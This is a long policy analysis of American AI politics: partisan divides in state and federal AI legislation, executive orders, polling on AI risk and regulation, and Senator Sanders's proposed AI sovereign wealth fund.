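This went badly in committee, where the debate was an old argument about criminal justice. Supporters said the software could bring in racial bias, and Representative Hartgen denied that it did. A speaker for the state's criminal defence lawyers objected to the bill. He said the existing bail system was unfair to people without money, and that the bill would delay a reform that addressed this real injustice because of a theoretical one.

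Chaney then shifted his argument to secrecy. He said the main problem was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. The bill narrowly got out of committee, and he agreed to amend it. The final version dropped the requirement to prove the tools were fair but kept public access to the documents behind them, with no exception for trade secrets. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union interested legislators who had opposed the bill by describing a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The bill, which was now about how the state uses software, passed unanimously.

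The bill succeeded partly because it served a business interest. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, was central to drafting it. The software was meant to help courts release more people without bail, and the coalition's members lose business when that happens. Republicans who listen to business were therefore hearing from a business that wanted regulation. Legislators reached agreement by removing the requirement that had mattered most to people worried about racial bias.

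Colorado passed one AI law on party lines and another, a year later, with some Republican support. The first, in 2021, addressed discrimination in insurers' use of AI. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among those who opposed it or wanted radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The second law paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Several Republicans voted for it, including some who had spoken strongly against the insurance law, even though a pause is a tougher measure than the testing and reporting required of insurers. The two bills differed in almost every way, including subject, witnesses and whether they regulated companies or the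 government, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

In Illinois, the choice of policy tool seems to have affected party support. A 2019 law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI on interview videos had support from both parties. A 2021 amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and a small group of Republicans voted against it, although it had no enforcement provisions.

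### What the legislators said

Jacobson and colleagues also emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. They received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. About 65% of respondents thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96% wanted careful management of AI. Respondents disagreed when the questions became more specific.

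| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% |
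| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The parties differ most over policing and weapons, where they disagreed long before AI, and hardly differ on recommendations and self-driving cars, where they had less history of disagreement, as the theory of triggers predicts. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of building up the government's own AI capacity and expertise, and they ranked private companies much higher among those legislators should listen to.

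The survey found no significant difference between the parties, but it may have been too small to detect one. It included only about 43 Democrats, so each of them counts for more than two percentage points in their party's results. Republicans made up 65% of respondents, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Legislators who answer an email about AI policy may also be more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

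The case studies are limited in a different way because all four concern laws that passed, in three states. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe bills killed by party conflict, where the triggers would have done the most damage. Nearly everything they studied also predates ChatGPT. The survey didn't ask about advanced general-purpose models or loss of control, and the laws dealt with bail, hiring, insurance and facial recognition. The study is good evidence about how an AI bill can avoid a party fight, but weaker evidence about frontier labs, which now have money and lobbyists that Clearview AI lacked in Colorado.

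Jacobson and colleagues called some of this agreement a "pseudo-consensus" and expected it to break down. A Republican might accept a notification rule because it costs little and implies that using AI is fine, while a Democrat might accept it as a first step towards something stronger. The two can vote together until someone proposes a stronger rule.

### From Biden's order to "AI opportunity"

AI started out as a bipartisan issue in Congress, too. Jacobson and colleagues list 13 federal AI bills with support from both parties, on subjects from election deepfakes to risk management in government. Later events are mixed evidence on whether AI has become partisan.

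| Date | Event | Where politicians divided |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Joe Biden signs an order on AI safety | Between the parties, once Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| 2025 | Vance dismisses AI safety as a theme in Paris; the AI Safety Institute gets a new name | Between the parties |
| July 2025 | The Senate rejects a ten-year block on state AI laws, 99 to 1 | Inside the Republican Party |
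| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Between the parties and inside the Republican Party |
| Early 2026 | The White House opposes an AI safety bill by Utah Republicans | Inside the Republican Party |
| June 2026 | Trump signs an order on voluntary testing | Neither pattern fits well |

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) named fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could worsen, along with lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. The order thus tied AI safety to racial and social equity, the description that had divided legislators in Colorado and Illinois. Using an executive order also did not help build bipartisan support, because a president can sign one without any votes from the other party. No Republican in Congress had to support this one or had a reason to defend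 it later.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and signed a replacement three days later. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* reported that the new order directed advisers to find anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Both presidents objected to bias, but Biden's order listed it next to discrimination, while Trump's meant political slant in AI systems. This is a clear case of competing problem definitions. The repeal alone is weaker evidence that AI became partisan, because Trump revoked a number of Biden's orders on the same day and might have revoked this one whatever its subject.

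Later events make a party split more convincing. In February 2025 Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had not come to discuss AI safety, the title of an earlier summit, but "to talk about AI opportunity". The federal AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though the new name does not show that its staff stopped testing models. Vance and the administration had treated "safety" as the other side's word, and a Republican who used it afterwards was at odds with the vice president. In Carmines and Stimson's sequence this is the first step, when leaders take visibly different positions.

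### The fight over state laws

The next big conflict did not follow party lines. In the summer of 2025, Republicans were trying to pass Trump's large tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. A state that passed an AI regulation would lose access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that state attorneys general and legislators from both parties opposed the moratorium, along with 17 Republican governors.

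Senator Ted Cruz of Texas pushed for the moratorium, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican, brought it down. POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that Blackburn objected to losing Tennessee's existing AI laws and said on the Senate floor that until Congress acted, "we can't block states from standing in the gap" to protect creators and children. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

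The lopsided vote exaggerates the agreement. Some senators had wanted the moratorium and at most one of them held out at the end, so most of its supporters must have given up on it for the time being, though they may not have changed their minds. Still, a simple party split doesn't easily explain the vote. Conservatives can defend children and local artists much more easily than an algorithm's fairness to racial groups, and the moratorium threatened states' right to make their own laws, which many Republicans value. In terms of triggers, Blackburn had moved AI into areas where Republicans were comfortable regulating.

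Trump pursued the same aim by executive order in December. According to Sanders and Schneier, he told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Sacks defended the order as protection from "woke" Democratic states. This was a clear party cue because it presented state AI laws to Republicans as a Democratic project, although Republican states were writing such laws too.

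Early in 2026 the White House told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill, which included transparency requirements for the industry. The bill's sponsor, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, complained to POLITICO about "an unelected federal bureaucrat" discouraging states from dealing with their own problems. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis opposed federal preemption and pushed an AI "bill of rights", which failed.

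Utah's bill, like a law Idaho had passed unanimously seven years earlier, was about transparency. The two are not equivalent, since Idaho's law covered tools used by courts while Utah's bill would have placed duties on AI companies. But the comparison supports a prediction by Jacobson and colleagues that agreement would get harder as AI developers learned to coordinate their lobbying. They expected conflict between the parties, whereas the conflict in Utah was between a Republican White House and Republican legislators.

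Many Democrats refused federal safeguards that were weaker than existing state laws, POLITICO reported, and preferred to wait until after the November elections, when they might have more power. The White House and most Democrats were therefore divided over a single national law that would replace state rules. They disagreed more about how to regulate AI than about its dangers, and the division was not complete, since the House proposal for a three-year preemption came from members of both parties.

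### The order on voluntary testing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the order, described earlier, that asks companies to let the government evaluate their models before a wider release. After Paris and the repeal of Biden's order, anyone who saw the issue as purely partisan would not have expected a Republican president to accept that the government should look at powerful models before the public gets them.

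The order is easier to understand because it uses voluntary testing. In the survey of state legislators, 53% of Republicans preferred government oversight and incentives without formal regulation, and voluntary testing fits that description. A Democrat who wants mandatory tests could also welcome it as a start. This is another example of the pseudo-consensus, and it would come under strain once someone tried to make the tests compulsory. However, the Thune-Klobuchar plan for mandatory testing does have a sponsor from each party.

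By August 2026 the parties' national leaders were some distance apart on AI, but the Republicans were far from united. Republican voters could take one cue from Vance or Cruz and the opposite one from Blackburn or DeSantis. In the drilling experiment, that sort of disagreement left people free to follow the better argument. The Republican disagreement may not last. Saunders notes that the party's pro-AI wing has donors and direct access to the executive branch to hold it together. The two parties' anti-AI wings have a common opponent but mostly propose different laws. For instance, Hawley concentrated on the legal immunity of online platforms, while left-wing critics tried to stop mergers.

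## How far apart are Republican and Democratic voters on AI?

Most voters in both parties are worried about AI and want the government to do more about it. In polls from 2025 and 2026, Democrats were 5 to 24 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want regulation, but more than half of Republicans usually wanted it too. The two groups differ more over whether to slow AI down, and they differ most when a pollster mentions Donald Trump.

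The polls vary in quality. The better ones use probability samples, which start from a random draw, usually of home addresses, so that nearly every adult could be chosen. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported two such surveys by the Pew Research Center, of 3,605 adults in March 2025 and 5,023 in June. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers about 1,300 adults in spring 2026 and mostly the same people again in the summer. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, summarised a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago.

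Other pollsters question people who have signed up to take surveys online, then weight the answers to match the population. This is cheaper, but the margins of error mean less. *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a Washington group that favours regulation, covers 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported its main result. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers 5,154 adults, mostly in July 2026. *Trump and AI* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, and YouGov (2026) also has an online panel. Politico polled more than 2,000 adults in September. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, gave Politico's results by 2024 vote instead of by party, which leaves out people who didn't vote.

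| Position | Source and date of survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Earlier figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 | 2023: 46% and 59% |
| At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity | Landymore, September 2026 | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 | None |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 | February–March: 77% and 53% |
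| Government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | Star-Telegram, June 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 | None |
| AI needs strict regulation | Rutgers, July 2026 | 62% | 57% | 5 | None |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 | YouGov, May–June: 71% and 66% |
| AI is advanced enough to pause development | Landymore, September 2026 | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 | None |
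| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 4% | 40% | 36 | None |

### Both sides are afraid

The near-perfect agreement in the first row was brief, because Democrats' concern was overtaking Republicans' in June 2025. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their concern fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. Democrats' concern had been rising since 2021, when it was 31%.

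Rutgers found a similar reversal. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while confidence among Americans as a whole had hardly moved from 46%. The change of president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump between the two surveys can explain at most part of this reversal, because Democrats were already growing more worried about AI under Biden.

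Which party holds the presidency probably affects trust in regulators even more. Anderson and Bishop reported that in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats trusted the European Union more than their own country. Some voters who want strict rules on AI may not want the current government to write them.

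Fear of extinction is common in both parties. According to Landymore, 17% of Americans were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, and Harris and Trump voters were about equally likely to think so. Only 22% saw a very small risk or none. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, more were concerned about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing it on their own (33%).

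### Both sides want rules

Support for regulating AI has been fairly steady over the short period covered by repeated polls. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September 2026 that 64% of likely voters thought the government needed to regulate AI, up from 61% in March. The margin of error was 3 points, so support may not have changed. About a quarter wanted the government to leave AI to the market.

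Annenberg provides the best evidence on the trend because it surveyed mostly the same people twice. The gap between the parties was 24 points in the spring and 22 in the summer. The share of Republicans who thought the government was doing about the right amount fell from 38% to 31%, and the share who said "too little" rose by most of that difference. Trump signed the order on voluntary testing between the two rounds. If the order had convinced Republicans that the problem was under control, the share saying "about the right amount" should have risen. The shift was small, though, and for the whole sample it was within the margin of error.

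The size of the gap depends on the question. People who answer "too little" are criticising the government of the day, which Democrats in 2026 were ready to do. People can support "strict regulation" without criticising anyone, and the gap in the Rutgers survey was only 5 points. Eichen and colleagues found a wider gap on strict regulation, 66% of Democrats to 54% of Republicans, but party made no significant difference once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. However, controlling for ideology removes much of the difference one is trying to measure, because ideology is a large part of what separates Democrats from Republicans.

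The figures for individual polls are also rough. The AI Policy Institute's finding that most Republicans support reviewing models before release is more reliable than its figure for the gap between the parties. The sample included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, so after allowing for the weighting, the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 points to about 21.

Politicians seem to have been further apart than voters for some time. The Republican and Democratic state legislators who answered the 2021 survey were 29 points apart on formal regulation. Researchers also surveyed local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. The officials expressed concern, optimism and uncertainty, and many felt underprepared. The harms they expected from AI included more political polarisation.

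### Slowing down is harder to agree on

Politico's poll is the clearest example of Trump and Harris voters agreeing much more about the danger of AI than about what to do. Most Trump voters thought there was at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity, but they were almost evenly divided on whether to pause development (44%) or continue because of the potential benefits (40%). Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%.

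Fear of falling behind China is probably a large part of the reason. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported from the same polling that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

AP-NORC found the same division when it asked what the government's priorities on AI should be. Large majorities in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. But Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with countries like China, and Democrats cared more about the environment (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A bill for human control of AI could therefore start with support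 from both parties and lose some Republicans if opponents argued that it would help China.

How much this worries voters depends on how the question is worded. In December 2025 Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage the risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. Unlike Politico's question, Fox's didn't mention that being careful might mean losing the lead. The result is good evidence that few people want recklessness, but we can't infer much from it about what they would give up to avoid it.

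The most striking change is in the party gap on whether AI is moving too fast, which went from 5 points in YouGov's poll around the start of June to 22 in AP-NORC's in September, mostly because fewer Republicans said "too fast". The share of all Americans who said so hardly changed over the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63% in February, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in September.

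One would expect this if Republicans had started following their leaders. In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, and Trump publicly opposed one and attacked the "doomers". AP-NORC did its interviews about ten days later. The gap in its poll is too large to be due to chance. Given the margins of error that AP-NORC (2026) reports for each party's supporters, the gap is probably between 16 and 28 points. The increase is less certain because the two pollsters used different samples and wording. Only another poll by one of them could settle whether Republicans changed their minds.

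### Neither party has won voters' trust on AI

Four polls from 2026 seem to disagree about which party voters trust more on AI.

| Source | Month | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | April | 51% | 46% |
| New York Times/Siena | September | 40% | 42% |
| Rasmussen Reports | September | "Significant advantage" | Behind |
| AP-NORC | September | 23% | 21% |

The Fox figures are from *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026), and the Times figures are from *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Two of the three leads with published figures are only 2 points. The share of people who chose a party varied much more, from 97% in the Fox poll to 82% in the Times poll and 44% in AP-NORC's. AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party, and 39% did. Nearly 2 in 10 said they trusted both equally. Americans will name a party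 when a pollster pushes them, but many don't have much confidence in it.

Party supporters aren't much more confident. Ortutay and Sanders reported that only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better at handling AI, and roughly 3 in 10 of each chose neither party. In the terms of issue-ownership theory, neither party owns AI yet. The Republicans' narrow lead on AI in the Times poll is still odd, because Democrats led on every other issue, including immigration and the economy. Rothschild noted that Republicans were 15 points ahead among voters aged 45 to 64 and 32 points behind among those under 30.

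In AP-NORC's poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were both too relaxed about the risks and wanted new regulations. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's work as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and another 42% weren't sure about it.

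In the same survey, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, a gap of 7 points, compared with 36 on Trump's handling of AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* described a survey comparing Trump with Kamala Harris, whom he beat in 2024. The parties were 65 points apart on whether Harris would have done better at regulating AI. This was the smallest gap on any issue in the survey (the gap on immigration was 75 points), and 24% thought the two would have done about the same. AI looks much more like an ordinary partisan issue when questions name politicians, though a somewhat milder one.

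### AI at work

Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do, which might suggest that the parties are also splitting over the technology itself. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, tested this with the Gallup Workforce Panel, a regular survey of workers. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans reported using AI frequently. The gap was about the same in the previous quarter, at 27.8% and 22.5%, according to an earlier version of the paper.

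Bloom and Makridis then compared Democrats and Republicans with the same level of education, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, the difference reversed. Democrats are more likely to have the kinds of education and jobs associated with AI use, and their employers tend to be more supportive of it. A Republican and a Democrat in similar jobs at the same employer probably use AI about equally. Annenberg's summer survey, which asked about any AI use, not only use at work, found that about a third of each party's supporters use it frequently.

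Through 2025, the parties' supporters did not differ significantly in how likely they thought AI was to displace them from their jobs. By the first quarter of 2026 there was a small gap of 4.2 percentage points, which differences in education and occupation did not explain. Bloom and Makridis suggest that beliefs may be starting to diverge faster than the circumstances behind them. Annenberg's spring survey, from about the same time, found that 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. If the two surveys are measuring the same thing, Democrats are more pessimistic than Republicans about work.

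### How much weight the polls can bear

Voters can sincerely support a policy without caring much about it. When Puck (2026) asked voters in April for the two biggest issues facing the country, only 3% named AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. In that survey, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Some of those who thought extinction likely may not quite believe their own answer, and others may think no politician can do anything about it. Both surveys came before the surge of attention in September, but they suggest that 64% of Republicans supporting reviews of AI models doesn't necessarily mean that a Republican who votes against them is at political risk.

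AI is a low priority for voters, but they don't answer questions about it at random. Annenberg asked the same people about AI's expected effect on the country in the spring and again in the summer, and the correlation between their answers was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 that the first answer was no guide to the second. The correlation was almost the same (0.66) for how often people used AI themselves, which they ought to know. Annenberg gave no such figure for its question on regulation. Many people have no view on the details of policy, and a third could not say whether the federal government or the states should take the lead.

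Wording matters even more for a pause than for the race with China. Three pollsters got three very different levels of support.

- The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe.
- Politico found 48% in favour in September 2026, when the alternative was to go on building for the sake of the benefits.
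- Quinnipiac University Poll found 30% later that month who would stop development until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. It offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down.

Events that year should have raised support for a pause, so the fall is much more likely to come from the alternatives respondents were offered. Many people want AI companies to slow down somehow, and will accept a pause if nothing milder is available.

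Advocacy groups often choose wording that suits them. In polling promoted by Working Families Power, a progressive group, 73% agreed that AI should "work for working people, not just make billionaires richer", The New Republic reported. That is hard to disagree with, and a Republican who agrees hasn't endorsed any law. Still, a sponsor's interest doesn't make a result false. The AI Policy Institute's question about reviewing models is reasonably plain, and its finding fits with those of pollsters who have no stake in the matter. For people who have only seen the question in an advocate's press release, it helps to find one that mentions costs. Quinnipiac asked about making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were still in favour.

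The main limitation of these polls is that they can't show what would happen to the agreement if party leaders took clear and opposite sides. That needs an experiment like the one Druckman and colleagues ran on oil drilling. A search found no experiment that randomly attached a party or leader to an AI policy. The closest was *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a plan for a study of 600 to 800 people. Some participants would reflect on their economic identity, some on their cultural identity and some on neither. They would then divide $100 between charities and say which AI policies they support. The study could show whether people see AI as a matter of class or of culture, but it leaves the parties out.

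*Uncertain Signals* (Ma and Miles, 2025) described an imaginary trade agreement to Americans and randomly varied the parties' positions on it. Researchers could do the same for AI by describing mandatory testing of frontier models to everyone in the same words. One group would hear nothing about politics, a second that Trump supported the tests, and a third that Democrats in Congress supported them and Republicans opposed them. If about 64% of Republicans in the first group supported the tests but well under half in the third did, the present majority support among Republican voters would depend on Republican leaders not opposing the tests. If support were about the same in both groups, a Republican legislator who voted against testing would be going against voters who kept their view even after hearing the party's position.

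## Should the public own a share of AI companies?

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public a 50% stake in each of the largest AI companies. The shares would go into a public wealth fund, a publicly owned fund that holds company shares and spends the returns or pays them out. President Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman had already discussed a smaller, voluntary version.

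Some supporters of these plans mainly want ordinary people to share in the profits from AI, while others want the public to have a say in what the labs do. A fund can do one of these without doing the other.

### What the Sanders bill would do

The bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI. That includes income from AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The definition goes far beyond the frontier labs and would cover Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and the tax would apply only to the AI business.

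Companies would pay the tax by creating new shares and giving them to the fund for nothing. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones, so the fund would hold half of the 200 total. An investor with 10 shares would still have 10, but they would be 5% of the company instead of 10%. Because the company receives no money for the new shares, a company worth $1,000 should still be worth about $1,000, and the investor's shares would fall in value from $100 to about $50. If the founders hold special shares with extra votes, the fund would get an equal number of those too.

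Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company would also owe the fund one share for every share it issued later, including shares for staff. If a lab sold new shares to raise $200 million for chips, the fund would still own half the company, including half of the new money, without investing anything. The existing private owners would be $100 million worse off. If a company underpaid, the penalty would be calculated as if the fund were owed a majority stake of 60%.

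A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund. The president would nominate its seven members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader, for four seats, and the Speaker of the House, for three, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not hold shares in the companies or work for them for five years after leaving. One seat is for someone with experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. Sanders's summary, also called *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes this as a seat for "AI safety expertise", but the bill's wording would also allow someone whose only experience was selling AI products.

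The commission would cast the fund's votes and elect as many directors to each company's board as those votes allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block anything that needs a majority of shareholder votes, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass anything. The directors it elected would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency. They could do so even at the other owners' expense, and nobody could sue them for it.

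### What each person would get

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates the fund's size at $7 trillion. If its average value were that high, Congress could spend about $350 billion a year before running costs, or about $1,000 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States.

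- $7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion a year
- $350 billion ÷ 340 million people = about $1,030 each

Sanders's office also promises "more than $1,000", but Congress would have to approve any spending, and people would get that much only if the whole sum went to direct payments. The bill also lists healthcare, education, housing and the environment as uses for the money.

The $7 trillion estimate is uncertain. An opposing article in the Washington Examiner, *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab*, valued half of the top seven AI companies at around $2.5 trillion, which would pay about $370 a person. The bill covers many more than seven companies, which probably explains part of the difference.

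It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, notes that AI companies don't typically pay dividends, so the fund might own valuable shares and have nothing to spend. Under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell shares. But to cover a 5% payout from dividends, companies worth $14 trillion would have to pay out $700 billion a year, half of it to private shareholders. If the fund instead sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

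The bill draws on the work of two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they argue that such a large fund could regularly sell shares without losing influence over the companies. That might be true for a few years, but if the fund starts at exactly half, any sale leaves it unable to block a majority on its own.

### The case for a public stake

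In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so the wealth from it must benefit humanity. The companies trained their models on books, songs, journalism, code and conversations, mostly without asking or paying the people who produced them. In *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster*, the International Center for Law & Economics replies that available information becomes a productive asset only through enterprise and technical skill.

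Both the data and the skill are necessary, and neither side's argument establishes how to divide the value between the people who supplied them. Setting the public's share at half is a political choice. The argument from humanity's knowledge also supports the bill only imperfectly, because people all over the world wrote the training data and only Americans would get the money.

A better argument, which doesn't depend on anyone having stolen anything, is that the fund would work as insurance. If AI replaces many workers, income will move from workers to shareholders. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that governments would then lose tax revenue from wages just as more people needed help. AI shares should be worth most in that situation. If AI disappoints, the fund will pay little, but fewer people will have lost their jobs to it.

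An ordinary tax on profits would provide some of the same insurance. But a lab that spends all its income on new data centres may report no profit for years while its owners become very rich. Avi-Yonah quotes Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who add that if the public held a stake, a company could no longer report profits to shareholders and none to the tax authorities. He also cites the economist Dean Baker, who argues that the 21% corporate tax already makes the government a kind of partner, because it takes part of the profits and lets companies set their losses against future tax.

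Supporters often mention the wealth funds of Norway and Alaska. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that those governments already owned or controlled the oil and minerals that paid for their funds. The comparison does show that a government can own many shares without running every company it invests in, but not that it may acquire those shares without paying.

### Is it a tax or a seizure?

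The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that shares are private property and that taking half of them, as Sanders proposes, is plainly confiscation. Letting the owners keep the other half doesn't change this, on Somin's view, just as it wouldn't if the government seized half of someone's house.

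Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that taxes don't have to be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore the oyster beds of Chesapeake Bay. The judges treated the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz think company shares also fit that description.

The oyster case supports paying a tax in goods, but it doesn't settle whether a levy that gives the government half of a company is a tax or the confiscation without compensation that Somin describes. The investor in the example above would lose half the value of their holding and half their voting power, though the bill's defenders could point out that nobody would lose a share they already own, since the fund would receive only new ones. A court that cared more about the effect than the method would probably side with Somin.

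### Would it weaken the companies or protect them?

Economic critics say the bill would discourage people from building AI companies. The International Center for Law & Economics expects investors to worry about confiscation and companies to structure themselves to stay below the bill's threshold. A start-up with $199 million in AI income would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would have to give up half its shares. Some founders would stop expanding their companies or sell them in pieces. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* also objects that the bill would override company rules requiring the board or shareholders to approve new shares.

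Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might see less investment as a benefit. But reduced investment would be a crude way to slow development, because it would affect makers of warehouse robots as well as frontier labs, would not make the remaining work more careful, and would do nothing about labs abroad.

Critics on the far left call public ownership a bailout of AI companies. The bill guards against this to some extent, since the companies would get no money for their new shares and the fund could not rescue a failing company. But Congress could pass a separate rescue. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns from the right that a stake would give the government a reason to make sure the companies never fail. If a crash cut every voter's annual payment, Congress would be under more pressure to rescue the companies.

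David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, warned that a central government AI would have "even more totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior" than a digital currency run by the central bank (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He thought officials could use it to rewrite history, spy on Americans and make benefits depend on approved behaviour.

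The bill would put government appointees on the boards of all the large American labs at once, though it would not give officials direct access to a model, and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. If one party controlled both chambers of Congress, its leaders would write the lists for all seven commissioners, although only four could belong to that party. Sacks's warning applies less to a fund without votes. It also applies to private owners, who could use a dominant AI system to shape what people believe without having to publish anything.

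### How Trump and Altman came to like the idea

Altman had proposed something similar five years earlier. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) describes his 2021 essay, in which large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and every adult would receive cash and stock. If a fund kept all those shares instead of giving them out, it would own half of each company in a little under 30 years, so the proposal is closer to Sanders's plan than it sounds.

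Republicans had meanwhile become more used to the state owning shares. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, and Trump said he wanted more deals like it, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Many commentators were appalled. Steven Rattner, who ran the Obama administration's takeover of General Motors, called Trump's interventions "alien to traditional Republican principles", as Avi-Yonah notes. In May 2026 the administration announced $2 billion of stakes in nine quantum-computing companies.

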